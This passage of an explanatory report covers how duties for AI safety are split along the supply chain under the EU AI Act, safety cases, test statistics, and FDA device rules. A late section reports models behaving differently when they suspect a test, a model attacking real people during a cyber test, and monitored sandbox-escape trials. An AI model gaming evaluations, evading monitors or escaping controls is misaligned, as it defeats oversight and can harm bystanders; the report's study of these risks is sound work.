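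This overlap is likely because developers often build the filter from a similar model, with similar training data, and both read the same text. A second copy of the model asked to check the hospital summary may pick the same outdated reading from the file and approve the summary. A few lines of conventional code that compare the summary with the bedside monitor would catch the error, because the code doesn't rely on the file. Testers should run the model and its filter on the same difficult cases and count how often both fail.

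## Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

A tester needs access to both a model and its filter to run the same difficult cases through them, and a hospital may find that different companies control the two. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four roles in the supply chain: the model's provider, companies that train it further, companies that build it into a product, and deployers. One company can have several roles. The Act attaches different duties to the roles, and most are hard to carry out without information from someone else in the chain.

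### From the developer to the system's provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of that article of the AI Act, requires a developer that sells a model in the EU to prepare two sets of documents. The first is for the authorities, and the AI Office can request it. It covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties, though the developer may protect its trade secrets.

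According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must offer the second set of documentation without being asked. This set covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, input and output formats, integration instructions, and the type and origin of the data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from providing either set unless the model has systemic risk.

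That list does not include error rates. Suppose the developer knows that its model sometimes reports the older of two values in a long file. A company building a hospital product could argue that this is a limitation the documents must mention. But Article 53 expressly requires evaluation results only in the documents for the authorities, so the company may learn the maximum file length but not how often the model misreads a file.

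Article 25(4) partly fills this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers could share average performance, how it varies between settings, what makes it worse, and known vulnerabilities. Suppliers may consider some of this commercially sensitive, so Schnurr proposes that a regulator or trusted third party check the most sensitive material on the customer's behalf. The US Food and Drug Administration's master files, which let a supplier give confidential details to the regulator, work similarly.

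An agreement is harder to reach when another company sits between the developer and the deployer. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT model, so a firm that builds on Copilot may have no contract with OpenAI. Schnurr recommends that each company ask its own supplier for information, and that Article 25(4) bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This is practical because a provider may not know all the upstream suppliers. But one badly written contract could then keep information from everyone further down the supply chain. The recommendation would also reduce the number of customers that large suppliers have to answer, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared.

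### From the system's provider to the deployer

The provider of a high-risk system answers for the finished product. It must also write instructions for use, which cover the system's accuracy and the human oversight it needs. The deployer answers for what happens on its own premises. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the instructions
- assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it
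- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers before it introduces the system at work, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them

If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital therefore needs a way to run triage without its AI assistant and enough nurses who still know how to do it.

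Many deployers seem unprepared for these duties. A consultant writing in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that clients often dismiss their duties by saying, "That is the vendor's job."

Under the July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. Deployers of high-risk systems may also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would help a hospital check whether its assistant makes more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others.

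The model's developer also needs to hear about faults found in deployment. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must also report to the authorities, but Schnurr points out that the Act's article on serious incidents does not require companies along the chain to help one another investigate. Whether the model's developer hears about the old blood pressure reading may depend on the contract. If the developer doesn't hear, the water plant and the chat app may keep using a model with a fault that a hospital has already found.

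Companies in the same supply chain may also be supervised by different authorities. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office also supervises most systems that developers build on their own models, such as a consumer app. National authorities supervise most deployers, and they remain responsible for medical devices and critical infrastructure even when a developer builds the system on its own model. A regulator investigating a triage mistake may therefore have to ask another authority about the model.

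### The fundamental-rights assessment

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act also requires some deployers to write down whom the system could hurt. It applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, if they use a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

Before first use, the deployer prepares an assessment describing how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, and what specific harms they face. The assessment also sets out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. It may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, and it must update the information when circumstances change.

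A public hospital with a triage assistant would have to do this, but the water utility would not, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. The article does not require the deployer to say how much harm it will accept or to wait for the authority's approval. But since the hospital has to name the groups at risk, it could sensibly record an error limit for each group in the same document.

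### Three ways to become the provider

A deployer can acquire the provider's much heavier duties by what it does with a system. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

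A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the assessed purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for its shortlist of job applicants. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same, and it is unsettled whether it counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr writes that new filters, safety thresholds and arrangements for human review can also alter a system's risk.

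Most of the safeguards a hospital can adjust are on that list. A careful provider would therefore assess a range of settings in advance and state that range in the instructions. If the assessment covered referring 5% to 40% of cases to a nurse, a hospital within that range would still be a deployer, but one that referred only 1% might have become a provider without noticing.

A change of purpose can be just as hard to spot. A company that uses a general assistant's programming interface to build a tool for ranking job applicants clearly becomes a provider. Schnurr finds it less clear whether a company becomes one if it gives the same assistant to all its staff and some of them use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers. AI agents make the problem worse because an agent given a broad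 instruction may begin screening applicants even though nobody decided to use it for that.

The European Commission announced in December 2025 that it would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists responsibilities along the value chain and substantial modification among the planned topics. In May 2026 the Commission wrote in its draft on classification that separate guidelines on Article 25 were in preparation. They do not appear to have come out by early December. The Commission's guidance on plans for monitoring AI systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

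### When changing the model makes a new provider

A company that trains a model further can also become the provider of a *model*, with duties under Article 53. Under the European Commission's test, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A hospital supplier that trains the model on patient files might use 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/100,000 of the original computation, well below the threshold.

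Even a company that crosses the threshold has limited duties. It must document its own changes and the new training data, as the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also explains, but not the rest of the model. The Commission wants to avoid burdening the many firms that make small adaptations.

The test is easy to apply, but the amount of computation used in further training is a poor measure of its effect on safety. Experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a company could weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computation. That would be too little to make the company the model's provider. If it sells a high-risk product built on the altered model, it is still responsible for that product. If the product is not high-risk, the model's original developer may be the only company with a duty to test for such dangers, and it may never see the altered version.

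### Parts made without knowing the product

Carmakers often buy chips and software from suppliers who don't know which vehicle the parts will end up in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a plausible use for the part, such as helping to control the brakes, and works out the safety requirements it would have to meet. The supplier then builds and tests the part against those requirements and records its *assumptions of use*. One assumption might be that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding.

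The carmaker has to check each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is false, somebody must change the vehicle or the part, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

The developer of a foundation model could choose a plausible use, such as summarising patient files for nurses, and state the harmful-error rate it had measured under certain conditions. The files might have to be in English, be shorter than fifty pages and give a time for every reading, and the nurse might have to see the original next to the summary. A hospital that scans handwritten notes would know at once that the developer's figure did not apply to it.

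Acceptable-use policies are much less useful for this purpose than assumptions of use, because they mainly list what customers may not do. With assumptions of use, the developer also commits to how the product will perform if the customer meets them. That commitment is harder to make for a language model than for a chip, because a chip's inputs are far more limited. The developer would also need separate evidence for each assumed use, which might be worth the effort for a few large markets, such as hospitals.

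IEC 62304, the standard for software in medical devices, covers a supplier that offers no such evidence. It calls a component "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, if nobody developed it for a medical device or if adequate records of its development are missing. Operating systems are a common example. The device's manufacturer may use SOUP but has to manage the risk. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must:

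- specify what the component has to do and how well
- record its exact version
- check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could lead to harm
- plan how to handle the supplier's updates

When the manufacturer decides how rigorous its development must be, it assumes that the software will fail, so only protection outside the software can lower the safety class. In the formula for a tolerable error rate, this amounts to setting *p*, the harmful-error rate, to 1 and relying on a low *h*, the chance that an error leads to harm.

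Treating a foundation model as SOUP would require its developer only to keep a version fixed and publish a list of known faults. Even these steps are not routine. Developers publish system cards, but it is hard to find the faults that matter in a hospital in a card full of test scores. A model accessed over the internet may also change before the manufacturer has tested the new version.

The SOUP approach would suit the water plant, where a simple device can block a dangerous dose whatever the model outputs. It would suit triage less well, because no simple device can recognise an urgent patient who looks healthy. The hospital needs evidence about the model itself, so assumptions of use would help it more, but it can get them only if the developer volunteers them.

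### A hospital turns a chat assistant into a triage tool

Suppose a hospital subscribes to a general chat assistant whose provider excludes high-risk uses in its terms, marketing and technical documents. The hospital writes instructions for triage, connects the assistant to its patient records and tells nurses to follow the queue the assistant suggests. The hospital has changed the assistant's intended purpose and is now the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has changed the model's weights.

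The hospital therefore needs a risk-management process, a quality-management system and technical documentation. Under the part of the Act included in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, it must put the system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system before using it. For triage software, the assessment would normally follow medical device law. Once the system is in use, the hospital must monitor it, report serious incidents and correct faults. The hospital also remains a deployer, so it has to train its nurses, inform its patients and assess the effects on their rights.

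The hospital can produce some of the evidence itself. The table draws on the kinds of information Schnurr thinks providers may need from their suppliers.

| Provider's duty | What the hospital can find out | What it probably can't get alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | How delays harm its own patients | Faults the developer found, and how it tried to fix them |
| Check data quality | Whether its test cases resemble its patients | What the training data left out, and any checks for bias |
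| Show accuracy and robustness | The error rate on its own past cases | Which unusual inputs make the model fail |
| Keep logs | What nurses asked and what the assistant answered | Records inside the supplier's service, such as which filter intervened |
| Investigate incidents | What happened on its own wards | Whether other customers have met the same fault |

The July amendment seems designed for this problem. When someone else becomes the provider, the European Commission's *Article 25* now requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This hospital's supplier did specify that, so it can refuse to provide the documentation, disclosures and access.

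For general assistants, this exception may cover most cases. The clause on changed purposes covers only systems that are not already high-risk, and under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, all-purpose assistants without consistent limits are high-risk. So the clause will mostly apply to general assistants whose providers have ruled out high-risk uses, and those providers will usually have released themselves from the duty to cooperate as well. The two conditions are not identical, since a provider could advertise a plain writing aid without saying anything about conversion into a high-risk system. But that provider could also release itself by adding one sentence to its terms of service.

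The exception is reasonable from the supplier's side. A company that sells a writing assistant and clearly states that it is unfit for triage shouldn't have to share technical information with every customer who ignores the warning. But a supplier that wants revenue from hospitals without the duties has a reason to use the same wording. How far a supplier must go to enforce its exclusion is unsettled. Schnurr asks whether a statement in the terms is enough or whether the supplier also needs technical measures, such as a filter that blocks triage requests.

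The hospital might rely on Article 25(4), which has no such exception. Schnurr finds it unclear whether Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement from a supplier that has ruled out its system's conversion into a high-risk one, and recommends letting suppliers opt out of this requirement too. Article 53 has no opt-out either, but it protects companies that intend to integrate a *model*, and the hospital has adapted a finished assistant. Even if Article 53 did cover the hospital, the documents would describe the model in general terms.

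The hospital can then only test the model from outside. It could use its past cases to tune how often the assistant refers patients to a nurse, and the resulting error rate would be evidence of accuracy. But the hospital still would not know why the model fails or what was in its training data, and an outside assessor is likely to ask. The hospital would do better to buy a product sold for triage, or to sign an agreement with the supplier before building anything.

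### Who is better placed to prevent the harm

Deployers are arguably closest to the harm. The hospital sees who waited too long and what happened to them, knows that one nurse covers two desks at night, and can switch the assistant off within minutes. A developer with thousands of business customers doesn't have this information, and Schnurr notes that suppliers may not even know that a high-risk system contains their product. Rules that held the developer responsible for every use would push it to forbid useful ones.

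A deployer can observe only how the model behaves. The developer can inspect the weights and the training data, compare reports from many customers, and fix a fault once for everyone. Many deployers also lack the staff for serious testing. If a thousand clinics each had to test the same model thoroughly, most would do it badly, and they would duplicate one another's work.

Barrett and colleagues sensibly propose that an organisation should take on a risk task if it has the necessary information and capability, has the opportunity to develop them, or has substantially more of these than others in the chain. Including opportunity stops a developer from avoiding a duty by choosing not to investigate. Under this rule, the developer should test the model and disclose its faults, even when the law lets it refuse. The hospital should measure its patients' outcomes itself rather than rely on the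 supplier's advertised figures.

A contract could divide these duties using the formula for expected harms, *N* × *p* × *h*. The developer would be responsible for the model's error rate under stated conditions, and the system's provider for *p*, the error rate of the finished product. The hospital would be responsible for *N*, the number of uses, and *h*, the expected harms per error. But *h* also depends on what the errors look like, because a nurse can catch a blood pressure of 900 but is unlikely to catch a plausible reading from that morning. If the developer tests the model alone and the hospital trains its nurses on obvious mistakes, nobody will measure how often nurses miss the errors this model makes. The contract should specify who runs that test and who pays for it.

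## Showing that a deployment meets its level

Even with a good contract, the hospital has evidence from three organisations: the developer's test scores for the model, the provider's error rate for the finished product, and the hospital's own count of how many errors its nurses catch. Someone has to show from this combined evidence that the deployment causes no more than one harmful error in 5,000 uses, which safety engineers do with a safety case.

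### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant makes a harmful error in at most 1 in 5,000 uses". Evidence is something people can check, such as the results of several thousand test cases. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it would have to explain why the test cases resemble next winter's patients.

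Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Without an argument linking the two, a reader can't tell why the tests used as evidence would have revealed a new kind of attack.

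A large claim usually needs several smaller ones beneath it. The hospital might split its claim like this:

- The provider measured the error rate on cases like the hospital's.
- On the ward, the assistant receives the same kinds of data as in the test.
- Nurses catch errors as often as the hospital assumed when it set the limit.
- The hospital will notice if any of this changes.

Lee and colleagues explain why this is harder for AI than for a train or an aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, so they know what it should do before they test it. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and many tasks have no agreed list of right answers. AI safety cases therefore often rest on the claim that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. But nobody may have certified the old way of working, so a hospital that claims its assistant is no worse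 than its nurses first has to measure how well its nurses perform.

### The BIG argument

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, from the University of York, is a template for a whole safety case. Habli and colleagues start at the top with ethics, then move down to the system in its setting, and finally to the model.

The ethical claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. A hospital would have to identify who benefits from faster triage and who is harmed by triage errors. If patients who speak little English suffer most of the errors and gain almost nothing, the ethical claim fails, however good the average outcome is.

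At the system level, the hospital describes where and how staff will use the assistant, lists the hazards, and derives a safety requirement from each. It must also argue that the assistant stays safe when conditions no longer fit the description, for example when the records server fails. The description has to match how people really work. Habli and colleagues give the example of drug infusions in intensive care, where the official procedure requires a written prescription before the infusion starts. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start the infusion and that the prescription will follow. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could delay the drug.

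The requirements then pass down to the model. In one of the York examples, a model recommends treatment for sepsis, and the hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The researchers penalised such changes in training and gave the model information about how much each dose differed from the last one, which reduced the rate to 8%. Measuring the hazard gave developers a target for training, and the lower rate became evidence for the system's safety. The rate was still more than twice the clinicians', so the safety argument for the system would have to cover the remaining risk, perhaps through a limit on how fast the dose may change.

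That method suits a model built for one purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list the hazards of every ward that may use it. The developer's part of the argument therefore starts from capabilities. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model lacks it or that controls reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues compare such capabilities to what engineers call a common cause failure, which can affect many applications at once.

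A triage product needs both a general argument and a purpose-specific one. The developer supplies the general argument about its model. The provider adds the argument about triage, including how the product retrieves patient records and how it performed on triage cases. The hospital's argument about its ward depends on both. Where these arguments connect, a separate argument should give reasons to be confident that, for example, the list of hazards is complete.

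The template makes missing evidence easy to see. If the developer has no evidence about long patient files, that part of the hospital's claim is unsupported. But Habli and colleagues take their examples from several different systems, and none follows a general-purpose model from the developer's tests to its use in a particular ward. They describe arguments for general-purpose models as at an early stage and ask for more case studies.

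### Evidence that carries over

The four deployments of one model can share some of this evidence.

| Evidence | Can deployments share it? | What each must add |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Mostly | A check on any tools or further training that could add to the capability |
| Known weaknesses | Yes, as a warning | Tests for the same weakness in its own files |
| Resistance to misuse | Partly | New attacks on its own instructions, filters and tools |
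| Accuracy on standard tasks | Partly, if the conditions match | An error rate on local cases |
| User behaviour | No | Observation of its own users |
| Human supervision | No | A count of the errors its own reviewers miss |

Evidence that a model lacks an ability carries over best to a deployment, provided the testers tried hard to bring the ability out. If experts with good tools couldn't get a model to plan a cyberattack, a nurse is unlikely to get it to do so by accident. Evidence about accuracy carries over less well. Habli and colleagues report tests of image classifiers on increasingly hazy pictures. All the classifiers got worse, but at different rates, and the best one on clear pictures was not always the best in haze. For the same reason, a hospital that scans handwritten notes shouldn't choose a model by its score on clean, typed files. Evidence about supervision doesn't carry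 over at all, because the model's developer can't test how well a hospital's nurses catch errors.

Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of safety cases that government bodies or accredited outsiders have checked. Auditors could use it to compare systems and trace changes between versions. A water utility could look up faults there that a hospital had found in the model they both use.

### How many clean tests are enough

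Suppose the assistant's true harmful-error rate is *p* and the hospital runs *n* test cases. Each case has a chance of 1 − *p* of going well. If the cases are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

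When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent, representative tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Showing that the hospital deployment meets its limit of 1 in 5,000 therefore requires about 15,000 tests without a failure. The water plant's limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million, or 300 years of consultations at 10,000 a year.

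Conformal risk control, the method for tuning how often the assistant refers patients to a nurse, needed only 4,999 error-free cases for the hospital's limit. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits the error rate only on average over all the sets of past cases the hospital might have drawn. If the hospital happened to draw an easy set, its assistant's error rate could exceed the limit. After 4,999 error-free cases, the 95% upper bound on this particular assistant's error rate is still about 1 in 1,700.

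The hospital can save some work by testing only urgent cases. If one arrival in ten is urgent, the hospital's limit equals 1 in 500 urgent patients, so 1,500 urgent cases without a failure are enough. A hospital with 100,000 arrivals a year sees that many in about eight weeks. If it wants the same confidence for the tenth of its patients who speak little English, it needs 1,500 urgent cases from that group, which is about a year and a half of records.

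An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 cases without an error. The hospital can instead allow a few errors, but it then needs more cases, about 23,700 if it allows one error and about 31,500 if it allows two. It has to choose how many errors to allow before testing starts, because if it keeps testing until the result looks good, it will eventually pass an assistant whose error rate is too high.

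The tests must also be independent. Rewording 100 patient files in 150 ways each produces 15,000 prompts but far fewer independent cases, because a model that misreads one version of a file may well misread the rest. Reviewers also have to recognise the failures, and if they notice only half of the assistant's errors, the hospital needs twice as many cases.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered the kind of target that aviation sets for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take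 over 300 years.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by running several independently written programs and combining their outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli objected that the expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and that confirming this at such low failure rates would take the same impossible amount of testing. A developer who multiplies the error rates of a model and its filter also assumes that they fail independently, and has the same difficulty confirming it.

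In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much reassurance a clean record gives. Take an observer who begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees a program run for *t* hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

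If a system has run without failure for some period, the chance that it will run without failure for another period of the same length is one half. On this evidence alone, a water plant that has had ten years without contamination has even odds of getting through the next ten. That record is far too short to show that the plant meets its target of one contamination in a thousand years.

Computing power has become much cheaper since 1993, and a developer could now ask a model 3 million questions fairly easily, but realistic plant situations with known right answers are scarce. A simulator can generate them, but the safety case must then also establish that the simulator includes the conditions in which the model fails. The utility will usually do better to add a separate protective device, which reduces what it has to prove about the model.

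### A good consumer record

The rule of three requires tests that represent the new deployment. Consumer conversations don't represent a hospital's cases, so a developer can't count them toward the 3 million tests, even if its consumer app has already handled a billion conversations.

Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 1 in 100,000 routine cases and 1 in 100 hard cases, which involve long files with conflicting readings. Hard cases are rare in the app but common in the hospital.

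| | Consumer app | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard cases | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Errors in routine cases, per million uses | 10 | 8 |
| Errors in hard cases, per million uses | 1 | 2,000 |
| All errors, per million uses | 11 | 2,008 |
| Average error rate | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The same model's error rate is about 180 times higher in the hospital than in consumer use, and ten times the hospital's limit. A larger consumer record wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the average error rate in consumer use more precise.

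Updates can mislead in the same way. If a new version makes routine errors ten times rarer, the app's errors fall from 11 to 2 per million uses, which its users may well notice, but the hospital's errors fall only from 2,008 to 2,001.

The consumer record still has some value if the developer sorts it. A billion conversations would include 100,000 hard cases, and the hospital would learn far more from the error rate on those cases than from the overall average. But the developer would have to find them and check the answers. Users who receive an outdated number often never learn that it was wrong, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, even in consumer use.

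### Models that suspect a test

A test is also unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published new findings about this on 2 December 2026, in work mainly about monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

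In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as usual, so the 96% doesn't measure how far off the results are. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal activity and scored the narrower question of whether its awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. They found this connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

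It isn't obvious whether a model will do better or worse in safety evaluations than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

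*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which one sentence added to the prompt made Claude Fable 5.2 look much better. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence changed Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. The result may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence partly named the objective as well as announcing a test.

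Running more tests that a model can recognise as tests won't measure how it behaves in other cases. If it takes shortcuts in 7% of recognisable tests and 34% of other cases, another 10,000 recognisable tests will only give a more precise estimate of the 7%.

Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions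 a simulation. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a failed test by arguing that the model thought it was being tested.

For the hospital, test awareness is probably a smaller problem than the mix of cases. Errors such as reporting an old blood pressure aren't deliberate, although the model might read a file more carefully if it recognises a test. The hospital can largely avoid this problem by running the assistant silently on real arrivals for a few months, since nothing in the inputs would suggest a test. It can then compare the assistant's suggestions with the nurses' decisions and the patients' outcomes. A silent trial can't measure how many errors nurses catch, because they never see the output, so the hospital needs a supervised trial afterwards.

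Developers of agents face a harder task, because records from real use may be incomplete too. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a developer that offers six months of clean logs as evidence would need to show what its monitor misses.

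### Doubts about the case itself

A safety case can be wrong even if every test in it is right, because one of its arguments may be bad. To quantify this risk, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a fragment of a case about cyberattacks with only seven components and calculated how confident one must be in each to be 95% confident in the whole fragment. If the components are independent and all must hold, the answer is 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole fragment falls to about 70%.

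Real safety cases have far more than seven parts. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim would help, because one could fail without invalidating the others. A developer can also make a weaker claim, since "the chance of losses above a stated sum is below 1%" is easier to defend than "the model poses no risk".

For very low limits, this doubt can matter more than the tests. Suppose the water utility is 95% sure that its adviser meets the limit of 1 in a million. If the case is wrong, the real error rate might be 1 in 1,000. That 5% chance alone would then add 1 in 20,000 (0.05 × 0.001) to the expected error rate, which is fifty times the limit.

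Some critics think that safety cases also make people's judgement worse, because an author who has to argue that a system is safe starts from the conclusion and looks for support. Feakins and colleagues discuss one such critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A similar worry arose after a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, when the official review highlighted the danger that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic paper exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is no robust evidence of how well they work and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible.

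Feakins and colleagues reply that the trouble comes from writing the safety case at the end of development. Many safety cases for advanced AI justify a finished model because testers found nothing wrong with it. Nobody would accept an aircraft only because it hadn't crashed in tests. Aircraft engineers reduce the danger through decisions made throughout development. A proper safety case records those decisions from the start and is updated as new hazards appear, until the system is retired.

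That answers the charge of paperwork well but only partly answers the charge of bias. A team that has worked on a case for three years may be more attached to it than one that wrote it in a week. Barrett and colleagues offer a better remedy for bias, which is to appoint challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit job is to find flaws. A hospital could do this cheaply by asking a triage nurse who distrusts the assistant to test it for a month before the ward relies on it. The nurse would use the developer's list of known faults to look for patients the assistant would put in the wrong queue.

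## Consumer chatbots and medical devices built on the same model

A hospital can ask a sceptical nurse to test its assistant for a month, but people who ask a model about their health at home have to judge the answers themselves. Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes finds his blood sugar is too high before breakfast and wonders whether to take more insulin tonight. If he asks a consumer chat app, the model answers from its training and what he tells it. If his doctor has prescribed an insulin app, the same model might only collect his reading and pass it to a calculator that follows the doctor's plan. In the United States, a regulator will normally have reviewed the insulin app but not the chat app.

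### What makes software a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. As in the EU, this depends on the intended use rather than the underlying model. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists several functions that the law excludes, such as keeping patient records and encouraging a healthy lifestyle in ways unrelated to disease. A chat app sold for everyday questions can therefore stay outside the FDA's review even if many of its users ask about their symptoms.

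Makers of medical products can use the same exclusions for individual features. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. The company said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA before selling it, according to MedTech Dive.

The law also excludes some decision-support software for health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. There is no equivalent exclusion for software used by patients. The FDA's rules might therefore cover software that gives patients advice about insulin but not software that gives doctors the same advice.

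In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This helps companies that sell chat assistants to doctors, because these assistants tend to give a single recommendation. It probably helps a triage assistant less, because a nurse with a full waiting room has little time to review the reasons for each ranking.

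Software that falls outside the medical device rules still makes mistakes, and the FDA will not have checked how many. A hospital that buys it has to set its own limit on errors and test whether the software stays within it.

### The FDA's two axes

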